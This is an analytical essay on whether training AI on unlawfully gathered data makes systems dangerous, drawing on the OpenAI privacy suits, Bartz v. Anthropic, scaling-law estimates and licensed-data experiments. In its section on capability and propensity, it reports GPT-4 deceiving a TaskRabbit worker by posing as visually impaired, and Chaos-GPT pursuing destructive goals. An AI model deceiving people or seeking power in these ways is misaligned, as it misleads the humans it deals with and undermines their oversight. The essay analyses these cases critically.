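# Whether training on unlawfully gathered data could produce a dangerously capable AI system

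## The argument and the lawsuit that made it

Modern AI systems learn from very large collections of text, images and sound. Developers copied much of that material from the public internet, usually without asking the people who wrote it or the people it describes. Whether they broke the law depends on data rights, the legal claims that people and firms have over data, which include privacy and data protection, copyright, contract terms, and rules on access to computers. Some critics also treat violations of those rights as a safety problem, arguing that an AI system built on data taken without permission could become dangerously capable or escape human control. Their opponents reply that provenance (where a piece of data came from, who handled it and under what permission) is a legal question and doesn't affect what a system can do.

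The fullest version of the critics' argument appeared in a lawsuit. On 28 June 2023 the Clarkson Law Firm, a public-interest practice in California, sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest financial backer, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The case was called P.M. v. OpenAI after the first of its sixteen plaintiffs, who all sued under their initials. P.M. was a software engineer who had answered technical questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow and worried that OpenAI had turned his expertise into a product that might one day replace him. K.S. was a six-year-old in Florida who asked ChatGPT questions through its microphone. The firm also sought to represent people who had never used ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had copied their words and pictures from the web long before the chatbot existed.

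Clarkson Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) is 157 pages long and lists fifteen counts, from violations of federal wiretapping and computer-fraud law to receipt of stolen property under the California penal code. None is a copyright claim. Most of the document deals with ordinary privacy issues, but its opening pages link privacy to the survival of humanity. The lawyers begin with physicist Stephen Hawking's 2016 warning that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history, and they write that the future he described has now arrived through stolen personal information. They allege that ChatGPT and related products "only reached the level of sophistication they have today" by training on misappropriated data, and that the companies' disregard for privacy law is "matched only by their disregard for the potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". They add that the companies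 now hold enough personal data to build digital clones of people and to predict and manipulate what those people do next.

The plaintiffs asked for a temporary freeze on commercial access to the products and on their commercial development until the companies could show the court that they had completed "some or all" of a list of measures. An independent "AI Council" would approve each use of the products in advance. The companies would disclose what data they collect, let anyone opt out, and delete or pay for the ill-gotten data "or the algorithms which were built on the stolen data". They would also add technical safeguards to stop the products from "surpassing human intelligence and harming others". In *Class Action Challenges OpenAI on Privacy*, its announcement of the suit, Clarkson Law Firm put two remedies ahead of the rest: the freeze, and "data dividends" for everyone whose information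 had gone into the models.

Some of these terms fit badly with the talk of extinction. A company that paid for the data could keep its model with all its abilities intact. The lawyers also said that AI research and development would continue "unaffected" during the freeze, because they believed the United States had to stay in a worldwide AI arms race. A laboratory could therefore have kept building stronger systems while the court held back the sale of weaker ones. The complaint doesn't explain how anyone would keep a technology below human intelligence or measure whether it had reached that level.

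### How training works

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT starts as a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set more or less at random. Everything it can later do comes from how training changes those numbers.

Developers first gather text and split it into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Clarkson Law Firm alleged that OpenAI had scraped 300 billion words, or roughly 400 billion tokens. It named five collections used to train ChatGPT: Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of the web; the text of web pages linked in posts with at least three upvotes on the forum Reddit; two sets of books; and Wikipedia.

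In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model works through such a collection and predicts each token from the ones before it. At every step it assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training program then looks up the token that really came next and computes a penalty from the probability p that the model had given it:

penalty = −log p

With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one chance in a hundred. The training program works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the penalty, and shifts all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it. The predictions improve over hundreds of billions of tokens, but learning spelling and grammar can only improve them so far. To predict the next line of a chemistry textbook or a computer program, a model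 has to learn something about how the chemistry or the program works, and nobody chooses these abilities one by one.

Post-training then shapes how the model answers, reasons and acts. Developers show it examples of good replies, then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, human raters or automatic checks score them, and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also use this stage to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The alleged violations extend beyond the first stage. Besides the scraping, Clarkson Law Firm accused OpenAI of training its models further on what users typed into ChatGPT, a practice the company had already announced it was curtailing.

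### Capability, propensity and loss of control

The complaint moves quickly between several kinds of danger that are worth separating. A capability is something a model can do. It is dangerous if it could help cause large-scale harm, as the ability to design pathogens or break into computer systems could. A propensity is what a model tends to do, given the chance. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

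Two of the lawyers' examples show why the difference matters. The first comes from a test of GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the paid version of ChatGPT at the time. The model hired a worker through the odd-job website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps automated programs off websites, and claimed to be a person with impaired sight. This is good evidence of a capability to deceive but much weaker evidence of a propensity, since one episode in a test is little guide to how often the model deceives people in ordinary use. It is also not a case of lost control, because the testers could have ended the exercise at any time.

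The second example is Chaos-GPT, a program that an anonymous user built on top of GPT-4 and set up to be destructive, power-hungry and manipulative. It listed the destruction of humanity among its goals and searched the internet for weapons of mass destruction. The bad propensity came from the user's instructions, but the program lacked the capability to act on it. The lawyers report nothing beyond the web search.

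People can also lose control of a system that doesn't resist them. The complaint includes a warning from Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, that industries and armies which build their operations on a model will not withdraw it when they discover a problem. Economic dependence of this kind could produce a system that nobody can shut down, even if the model was trained entirely on licensed text.

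### The argument in four premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion, though Clarkson's lawyers never set it out in steps.

1. **Dependence.** The system would lack its capability without the unlawfully gathered data.
2. **Hazard.** The unlawfully gathered data is what carries the dangerous knowledge or power.
3. **Control.** Gathering data unlawfully makes the resulting system harder to control.
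4. **Neglect.** A developer who breaks data law will also neglect safety.

*Conclusion.* Enforcing data rights therefore reduces the danger from AI.

Any one of the four premises could support the conclusion if it held firmly enough, so a critic has to answer each separately. If the dependence premise is true, strict enforcement would leave developers with less capable models, which can do less harm. If the hazard premise is true, enforcement could remove a particular danger even while models kept improving in other ways. If the control premise is true, lawfully built systems would be easier to govern at any level of capability. The neglect premise is about developers and supports the conclusion less directly. A breach of data law might serve as an early warning about a company, or the penalty might make the company more careful in general.

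The lawyers support the dependence premise by pointing to volume. They write that large language models need huge amounts of text, and that conversation between people is especially valuable because it makes the products sound human. This is consistent with how pretraining works. But the premise is about *unlawfully gathered* data, and the lawyers' own account of the data market weakens it. They say that a mature market for personal data already exists, in which buyers obtain consent and pay, and that OpenAI chose theft instead. If OpenAI could have bought what it took, the products depended on the data and not on the theft, and enforcement would have made them more expensive without making them weaker. The lawyers could have replied that no market could supply hundreds of billions of words from hundreds of millions of people. They did not, perhaps because the existence of a market helped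 them show that their clients had lost something of value. They also conflate the claim that the products would be less sophisticated without the stolen data with the claim that they would not be a multi-billion-dollar business, though one could be true without the other.

The complaint supports the hazard premise unevenly. In a few places it connects particular data to particular harms. It traces biased output to text from extremist websites, and the power to profile and manipulate people to the personal details that the companies collect. The link to impersonation is looser than the lawyers suggest. They describe Vall-E, a speech program, as able to imitate a voice it has never encountered from a three-second recording. A program with that ability can copy a person's voice without having trained on it. For the gravest harms on their list, the lawyers assume the hazard premise. They devote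 several pages to malware that rewrites itself to avoid detection, and several more to autonomous weapons, without identifying any unlawfully taken material that taught a model either skill.

The control premise gets the most dramatic language in the complaint and the least argument. The lawyers write that AI might exploit human beings or decide to eliminate the species as a threat to its goals, and they call several witnesses:

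- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind these models, who warned of AI systems "taking control".
- A survey of more than 700 AI researchers, half of whom gave a chance of 10 percent or more to human extinction or some similarly permanent disempowerment.
- An open letter of March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, which called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
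- OpenAI's own acknowledgement that worrying new abilities, such as making long-term plans and gathering power and resources, often emerge in more powerful models.

All of these warnings concern powerful AI in general. The letter's threshold was a level of power, and OpenAI's warning was about what happens as models grow stronger. The survey question was about future AI systems, though the lawyers present the answer as a verdict on the "plane" that OpenAI and its rivals were already boarding. The warnings would all apply to an equally powerful model trained only on text whose authors had agreed and been paid.

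One passage comes closer to supporting the control premise. The lawyers argue that OpenAI cannot reliably remove a person's information from a trained model, any more than a person can "unlearn" sixth-grade mathematics. This is a loss of control over information inside the model, and it matters a good deal to someone who wants their medical history removed. But it does not show that people would be unable to restrain or shut down the model itself, and licensed text would be just as hard to remove. A defender could still argue that more data makes a model more capable, and that more capable models are harder to control. That is plausible, but it depends on the amount of data rather than how it was gathered, so it does not support the dependence premise.

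Of the argument's premises, the complaint makes a real case only for the one about neglect. It accuses the companies of rushing the products to market without proper safeguards once they saw the profit in them, of releasing ChatGPT although OpenAI had acknowledged the risk of "Emergent Risky Behavior", and of continuing with a product that invented an accusation of sexual harassment against a law professor. It also cites Microsoft's decision to lay off a team responsible for ethics in product design. If all these accusations are correct, they show that the same two companies were careless about both data law and safety. The premise is the stronger claim that carelessness about data law predicts carelessness about safety. To support it, one would want to know how developers who respect data law handle safety. The complaint does not make that comparison, and did not need it to accuse these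 defendants of both failings.

The complaint states outright that enforcing the law would bring about "a safe and just AI future for all". The reasoning seems to be that a company's disregard for the law is a single habit with many effects, so a court that corrects it in one place corrects it everywhere. This is a plausible view of corporate character, but it is not a claim about how the data affects the AI system.

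### What became of the lawsuits

The first case lasted less than three months. All sixteen plaintiffs voluntarily dismissed it in a notice docketed on 15 September 2023, and they kept the right to file again, according to Bloomberg Law's *First OpenAI Web-Scraping Class Action Voluntarily Dismissed* (2023). The two-page notice to Judge Trina L. Thompson gave no reason, according to ClassAction.org's *Makers of ChatGPT Facing Lawsuit Over Alleged Theft of Consumer Data* (2023).

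Ten days earlier, on 5 September, new plaintiffs had filed another *Class Action Complaint* (2023) in the same court. At 121 pages, it was shorter than the first and repeated some of its section headings almost word for word, including one that describes the companies' business practices as "Offensive to Reasonable People". This second case became Cousart v. OpenAI. Clarkson was now working with the personal-injury firm Morgan & Morgan, and the complaint later grew to 204 pages. OpenAI and Microsoft denied the claims and asked the court to dismiss them.

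Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the complaint on 24 May 2024 in a two-page ruling. Brittain (2024) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft defeat US consumer-privacy lawsuit for now* that Chhabria found the complaint too long and so full of "unnecessary and distracting allegations" that he could hardly tell whether its legal claims were adequate. He objected to more than three pages on copyright in a case with no copyright claim, and to rhetoric and policy grievances that a federal court is in no position to resolve. He wrote that AI might well raise grave concerns for society, but that the plaintiffs had brought theirs to "a court of law, not a town hall meeting". He allowed them to file an amended complaint, and Ryan Clarkson, managing partner of the plaintiffs' law firm, promised one with "the requested precision and brevity".

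In this ruling, Chhabria did not decide whether OpenAI had gathered its data unlawfully or whether the data had made its models dangerous. American federal procedure requires a plaintiff to begin with a short and plain statement of the claim. At that stage the judge hears no witnesses and ordinarily takes the alleged facts as true, asking only whether the law would provide a remedy. Chhabria reported that the state of the complaint made even that question nearly impossible to answer. The passages he objected to as out of place in a lawsuit probably included much of the argument about catastrophe, which had the most rhetoric and policy grievances, but he did not decide whether that argument was true.

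A complete victory for the plaintiffs might not have settled the matter either. To win on a privacy count, they would have had to prove that the companies intercepted or took personal information without consent, and the resulting model's abilities would have had little bearing on that. The count in the original complaint that sounds closest to AI safety is failure to warn, in which Clarkson Law Firm called the technology defective and "unreasonably dangerous". Under that count, the firm described injuries from the disclosure of private information, disruption to people's identities and lives, and the spread of misinformation, but did not mention loss of control.

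## What makes training data unlawful, and whether that can affect a model

The lawyers who sued OpenAI in 2023 called its training data stolen. A developer can break the law with a piece of text in at least four ways, each depending on a different fact about how it got the text or what it did with the text afterward.

### Four ways to break the law

Data protection law covers information about identifiable people. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, anyone who collects or uses such information needs one of six legal bases, which include the person's consent, a contract with them, and a legitimate interest that their rights do not outweigh. Developers who copy the web can't ask millions of strangers for consent, so they usually rely on legitimate interest. Information about health, religion or politics needs a further justification. A developer without a legal basis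 breaks the law even if the person posted the information on an open web page.

Copyright protects how an author expresses something, but not the facts and ideas in the work. It gives the author the exclusive right to copy the work, and training involves making many copies, from the first download to the tokenized version that the training program reads. Each copy infringes copyright unless the author has agreed to it or an exception applies.

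Contracts can forbid copying that copyright law allows, and many websites' terms of service forbid automated copying. *Position* (Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, 2026), an argument about the liability of AI developers, cites the American case ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), in which a man bought telephone listings on a CD-ROM and put them online. Copyright doesn't protect bare facts such as telephone numbers, but the appeals court ruled that the licence in the box still bound him.

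Finally, gathering data may be unlawful because the developer had no right to access the computer that held it. The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress wrote to target hackers. Its limits became clearer in hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn, after hiQ copied LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view without logging in. In 2022, a federal appeals court concluded that this was probably not unauthorized access, because nothing restricted access to the pages. But later that year, a lower court found that the same copying had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

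### The same text in different countries

Suppose a magazine posts a short story on its open website with a machine-readable notice forbidding text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Utsunomiya and colleagues set out the rules that would apply. In the European Union, a directive lets companies copy works for mining if they have lawful access and the owner hasn't opted out in machine-readable form. The notice is such an opt-out, so a company in Munich would need a licence. Japan's Copyright Act permits copying for information analysis unless it would unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests. It has no opt-out clause, so a company in Tokyo could probably train on the story without asking. American courts would apply the four-part fair use test case by case.

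If the company took the story from a pirate site instead, the European exception would fail for a second reason, the lack of lawful access. The Japanese exception does not expressly require lawful access, though a court might well decide that piracy prejudices the owner.

Privacy rules differ at least as much. If a woman describes her illness in a forum post under her real name, European Union law still treats the post as personal data and gives it extra protection because it concerns her health. California's privacy statute, one of the strictest in the United States, largely exempts information that people have themselves made available to the general public.

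Whether copying is lawful can depend on who does it. In 2024 the photographer Robert Kneschke lost a case in Hamburg against LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures while building a dataset for AI research. The court agreed that the download was a reproduction under copyright law, but applied a scientific-research exception that a commercial developer could not have used.

A company could therefore train a model on the short story lawfully in Tokyo, then run the same program on the same text unlawfully in Munich and get the same model. This is evidence against the view that the illegality is what makes the model dangerous.

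### Two models trained on the same words

The case for treating provenance as a purely legal matter starts from what goes into a model. Four things determine the parameters of a trained model:

model = F(content, design, computing, chance)

A trained model depends on content, design, computing and chance. Content is the sequence of tokens the model trains on. Design is the structure of the network and the settings of the training program. Computing is the amount of calculation and the hardware that performs it. Chance enters through the random starting values and the random order in which the program processes the texts. Permission to use the texts is not one of these factors, because the training program receives only tokens, and a book produces the same tokens whether it was bought or stolen.

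Suppose one developer buys and scans ten thousand books, and another downloads the same books from a pirate site. After cleaning, the two have identical text. They use the same design, hardware and random starting values, and they feed in the books in the same order. At the first step, both models give the next token the same probability and incur the same penalty, so the training program changes their parameters by the same amounts. The models are therefore still identical at the second step, and at every later step for the same reason. The finished models have the same dangerous capabilities and the same propensities, and no test of them could show which developer had paid for the books. If the developers used different random starting values, the models would differ, but only as much as two models that the first developer trained with different starting values.

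Provenance can influence a model only by changing one of the four inputs. In practice, copies of the same book may differ. A scanned paperback contains misread letters, a pirated file may carry a banner with the name of the site, and a pirate library may hold several copies of one title. These differences can affect a model, which is more likely to memorize a passage repeated many times in training. But they are differences of content, and an honest developer who used a poor scanner and often bought duplicates would produce similar effects. Once the four inputs are fixed, knowing who gave permission does not help predict what the model will do.

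Utsunomiya and colleagues reach a matching conclusion from the other direction, although they write in favour of stricter compliance. They consider developers who train on unlawful data and later make the model forget it. The authors grant, for the sake of argument, that the technique works perfectly. For every prompt x and answer y,

P*(y | x) = P_retrained(y | x)

where P* is the probability that the repaired model gives the answer, and P_retrained is the probability for a model built from scratch without the unlawful data. They argue that the developer remains liable anyway, because the infringement was complete once the copy existed, much as a thief who returns the goods has still committed a theft. So two models can behave identically while their developers stand in different legal positions.

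They add that a model's parameters may themselves count as an infringing copy if someone could recover a book's text from them. This kind of infringement depends on what the model contains, but it wouldn't distinguish the two models in the thought experiment. Both would contain the same recoverable passages, and buying a paperback doesn't by itself give the buyer a right to reproduce it.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

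The closest real case to this thought experiment is a lawsuit against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, filed it in August 2024, and Judge William Alsup heard it in San Francisco. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes what Anthropic had done.

In early 2021 Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew to be pirated. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis, and in July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. The company could have bought books from the start, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic later became less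 keen on training with pirated books, for legal reasons. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to find another way to get books. Turvey sent publishers an email or two about licences and let the conversations lapse. His team then bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

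Anthropic had two partly overlapping sets of books, one bought and scanned and the other pirated. It had bought all nine of the three authors' titles at issue in the case, and had also pirated six of them, including five copies of Bartz's novel *The Herd*. Its engineers drew on both sets for the text mixtures used to train different models, and they compared the effects of using more, fewer or different books.

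Alsup had to decide whether any of this was fair use. The test has four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work. He applied them separately to three groups of copies.

| Factor | Copies made for training | Bought books, scanned | Pirated library copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
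| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
| Effect on the market | Favours fair use | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Alsup found training "exceedingly transformative", meaning that it put the books to a very different use from reading them. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave anyone copies of their work, but they argued that training it would flood the market with competing books. Alsup replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same. He found scanning fair on the narrower ground that Anthropic owned the paper copies and had replaced each with one digital copy that was easier to store and search, without passing any to outsiders.

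Every factor weighed against the pirated library. Anthropic had built a permanent collection for any purpose that might arise, and kept books even after deciding never to train on them. Each pirated file took the place of a copy the company could have bought. Alsup also doubted that anyone could justify pirating a book that was for sale, even for immediate use in training, but he said he didn't need to decide the case on that rule. He wrote that he did not base the decision on the company's bad faith, although Utsunomiya and colleagues read it as based on Anthropic's lack of clean hands.

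The judge did not distinguish between training copies made from pirated files and those made from scans, which is the part of the ruling most relevant to the question of danger. The wrong lay in getting and keeping the library. He also held that buying a book later would not excuse having pirated it earlier, though it might reduce the damages. Anthropic could thus own a lawful scan of *The Herd* and still be liable for its pirated copies of the same novel, even though no training program could detect the difference.

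The ruling came before trial, on a version of the facts that favoured the authors, and the rest of the case never reached a jury. It does not bind other judges. Two days later Vince Chhabria, the judge who had dismissed the second privacy suit against OpenAI, ruled for Meta in a similar copyright case but rejected the comparison with schoolchildren. He thought training on copyrighted books would often be unlawful, because a model's output could swamp the market for them.

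Anthropic settled with the authors before the trial over the pirated library, agreeing to pay $1.5 billion under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025). The settlement covers 482,460 works, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 20 July. That is roughly $3,000 per work before fees. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls this the largest recovery in a copyright suit. By early September, three law firms had filed two appeals over fees, and a class member had appealed over, among other things, the size of the payments and the exclusion of books with unregistered copyrights.

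The agreement divides the money equally per work, so the owners of a cookbook receive as much as the owners of a virology textbook. The payment is for copying a book, regardless of what a model might learn from it.

The terms on destruction also don't depend on what the books contain. Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies derived from them, within thirty days of final judgment, and certify in writing that it has done so. It may keep files that another legal duty requires it to preserve. It keeps every scanned book and every copy made from the scans. If it complies, it will delete its pirated copies of *The Herd* but can still consult the scanned one.

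The agreement doesn't require Anthropic to delete or retrain any model. One class member asked for AI models to be deleted, but the court overruled the objection because such requests went beyond the settlement and its available remedies. Anthropic also stated in the agreement that no part of the two pirate libraries had been in the training data of any language model it released commercially. Alsup's earlier order described models trained on portions of both libraries, which is compatible with Anthropic's statement if those models were never released commercially. The statement does not mention Books3. If the statement is accurate, a court order to retrain every commercial model without the two libraries would not have changed what those models could do.

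### Whose data it is, and what it is

Most data rights depend on who owns the data or whom it describes, such as the author of a novel or the patient in a medical record. The right permission can make the use lawful without changing the text.

Some material is unlawful because of what it is. No one can license images of child sexual abuse, because the law forbids possessing them whoever made them. Weapons secrets are a less clear-cut example, since a government can authorize its own staff to use them, but they too are restricted because of what they would let people do. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is restricted from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. In 1979 the government relied on that law to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The journalist Howard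 Morland had pieced it together from unclassified documents and interviews, and the case did not depend on his having stolen anything. A judge blocked publication for about six months, until similar material appeared elsewhere and the government dropped the case.

In this second group, illegality is a sign of harm, because legislators banned the material for its content. An evaluator who learns that a training set included classified weapons designs has learned something about what information the model might contain, whereas learning that books in the set were pirated reveals nothing about what was in them.

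Even here, illegality and harm match only roughly. Governments classify plenty of papers that are only embarrassing. A state weapons laboratory could lawfully train a model on real weapon designs, and that model would be far more hazardous than one trained on stolen novels. Personal data also complicates the distinction, since a person's home address is protected because of whose it is, but a stalker can use it to do real harm.

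Institutions mostly treat the lawfulness of training data and the danger of a model as separate questions. None of the four fair-use factors concerns danger to the public. In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, has three separately authored chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two are meant for every provider of general-purpose models. When the European Commission released the code in 2025, it explained that the third is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Under the Act, a model is presumed to belong to that advanced group if its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, regardless of how its developer obtained the data.

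The separate chapters are good evidence of how European officials understand the problem, but weaker evidence that they are right. Copyright lawyers and safety researchers have different expertise, which would be reason enough to give them separate chapters. The division is also incomplete, because the Act requires all providers to publish a summary of their training data, which could be useful to both groups.

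### What tends to come with unlawful data

A critic can accept all of this and still think data violations matter for safety. The two models in the thought experiment are identical because their training data has the same content by assumption. In practice, the law affects which texts a developer can get, how soon, and what the developer records about them. Legal status may therefore correlate with things that do shape a model or how people manage it, even though it has no effect of its own.

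The most obvious effect of gathering data unlawfully is on volume. A few downloads gave Anthropic more than seven million copies of books in its first two years. Buying books began only in 2024 and took a new executive, scanning contractors and many millions of dollars. It eventually yielded millions of books too, so piracy mainly saved the company time. A poorer developer might not have been able to afford a library that size. Loakman and Lin (2026) note in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, a survey of attitudes to AI, that a duty to get permission for all training data could favour companies in places with looser copyright law, because they would have much more text to train on.

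Unlawful collections may also differ in content from lawful ones. Library Genesis grew out of the sharing of scientific and technical books, whereas a bulk purchase of second-hand paperbacks will contain a larger share of novels and memoirs. A developer that switched from one to the other would change the subjects covered in its training data, but it could also buy the technical books from their publishers.

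Pirated collections can come with records of their contents. Anthropic downloaded catalogues of titles, authors and ISBNs with both of its big pirate libraries. It was harder to get the company to disclose what it had done with the books. It gave the authors' lawyers a spreadsheet showing the mixtures of data behind various models, then took it back, and Alsup complained that it had resisted putting on record which copies it used for training. A developer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to keep such information from everyone, including outside researchers who want to know what a model may have learned.

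The remaining factor is the developer's habits. Alsup found that Anthropic's pirated library had no internal controls on access or use, and that hundreds of engineers could make copies from it. This looks like carelessness that might extend beyond copyright, though it is one company's handling of one set of files. Anthropic turned away from pirated books because of the legal risk, and began buying lawful copies in bulk about a year before any judge had ruled against it. Legal pressure can evidently change how a developer gets its books, but nothing in the case indicates that it led Anthropic to test its models more carefully.

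## Whether advanced capability depends on data taken without permission

Unlawful gathering could still make AI more dangerous if it gave developers something they couldn't have got lawfully. The dependence premise is that a system would lack its capability without the unlawfully gathered data. Testing this requires knowing how much worse a model becomes when certain text is missing from its training data, and what its developer could have used instead.

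### What a smaller collection costs

Pretraining penalizes a model by −log p for each token, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The loss is the model's average penalty on text it has not seen before, so a lower loss means better predictions. Loss falls as developers add parameters or training tokens, though each addition helps less than the one before.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, trained more than 400 models to measure this. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) they fitted a formula to the results:

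L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict every next word. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. The constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Those values have since been revised. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper and found that the published formula fitted it poorly. Their fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. Both sets of values describe one laboratory's models and text, and a developer with cleaner text would get different ones.

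Suppose a developer has a trillion tokens and has to remove 8 percent of them. Only the third term changes, so the size of the model drops out:

rise in loss = B/D^β × (0.92^−β − 1)

With the 2022 values, B/D^β is about 0.179 and the bracket is about 0.0236, so the loss rises by 0.0042. With the 2024 values, it rises by 0.0026. The predicted loss of a model with 7 billion parameters is a little over 2, so the increase is at most about 0.2%. With the 2022 values, the developer could offset the increase by enlarging the model to 7.5 billion parameters.

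| Share of a trillion tokens removed | Rise in loss, 2022 values | Rise in loss, 2024 values |
|---|---|---|
| 8 percent | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| 50 percent | 0.038 | 0.025 |
| 90 percent | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Removing 90 percent of the training text does about forty times as much damage as removing 8 percent. Whether the dependence premise holds therefore depends largely on how much text the law would take away. A company would lose a modest share if it had to give up pirated books and the pages of websites that objected, but it would lose most of the web if it needed a licence for every page.

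The formula also assumes that the missing text is typical of the rest, because D measures only the number of tokens, not their subject matter. A developer who had to exclude every medical journal might see almost no change in the average loss, yet end up with a model that was much worse at answering medical questions.

### Leaving out the websites that objected

The 8 percent figure comes from *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025), which used FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages selected from Common Crawl. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, the file in which a website lists the crawlers it wants to keep out, but only as the file stands on the day of the visit. Many publishers began to block AI companies' crawlers in mid-2023, when copies of their pages were already in circulation. The researchers therefore took out every page from any site that was blocking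 at least one of a list of crawlers by January 2025, including pages collected before the block. This removed 8 percent of the tokens, with news, science and health sites losing the most pages.

They then trained two models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters and on 100 billion tokens. Across ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5 and the one trained on the filtered collection averaged 42.8. The filtered model's lead came entirely from WinoGrande, a test of identifying what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to. It scored 57.5 on that test and the other model scored 52.2, where guessing would score 50. On the other nine tests, the model trained on the full collection averaged 0.3 higher. With only one training run per model, gaps this small are best treated as no difference.

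Both models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment measures the effect of changing the content. The worked example above varies the volume and keeps the content fixed. In both cases, honouring the objections appears to reduce capability only slightly.

One reason is that the same information appears on more than one website. When Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news publishers, which supplied about another 4 percent of the tokens, the average was 42.6. Other sites had republished the articles or reported the same facts. In the filtered collection, 0.27 percent of documents still shared a long passage with a *New York Times* page, compared with 0.35 percent in the full collection.

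Medicine was the exception. The researchers took a filtered model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without medical pages from sites that had opted out. Those pages raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a set of public-health and scientific claims from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding back the news pages, or the mathematics and science pages, brought no consistent gain. In a model previously trained on only 90 billion tokens, even the medical pages made almost no difference. Leaving out specialized data can therefore have little visible effect on a lightly trained model but lower the scores of a better one, so the main result may not hold for much larger systems.

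An opt-out is also a poor measure of illegality, because its legal force varies by country. Many of these sites objected only after Common Crawl had copied them, and the filtered collection still consisted largely of pages whose authors had never been asked for permission. The experiment therefore measures the capability lost by excluding sites that object, which is far less than would be lost by training only on pages whose authors had agreed.

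### Training only on text with permission

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) set themselves the harder condition of using only text that was in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. They gathered eight terabytes from thirty sources, including research papers, patents, court rulings, parliamentary debates, old books, Wikipedia, program code and the question-and-answer forums of Stack Exchange. They left out several popular collections because of what they call licence laundering, in which someone reposts a work under a licence they had no right to grant. They also left out text written by language models, since nobody has established whether a model trained on unlicensed text can produce freely licensed output.

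After cleaning, about 1.8 terabytes remained, or roughly 460 billion tokens. To train Comma v0.1-1T, a model with 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, the researchers had to repeat many of the better sources six times. They trained a second model on two trillion tokens by running through the same mixture twice, and compared both with older models of about the same size and training length.

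| Model | Training tokens | School and professional subjects (MMLU) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | Programming (HumanEval) | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 |
| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 trillion | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 | 54.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 55.8 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
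| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 71.3 |

On average, the Comma models match Llama 1 and Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and they beat both at programming by a wide margin. Programmers have published so much code under open licences that a developer can train a model to program without taking anyone's work. The Comma models do worse on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can predict how an everyday scene will probably continue, and on PIQA, which tests practical knowledge of physical objects. Kandpal and colleagues cite earlier research which found that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sport. People seldom publish that kind of writing under an open licence.

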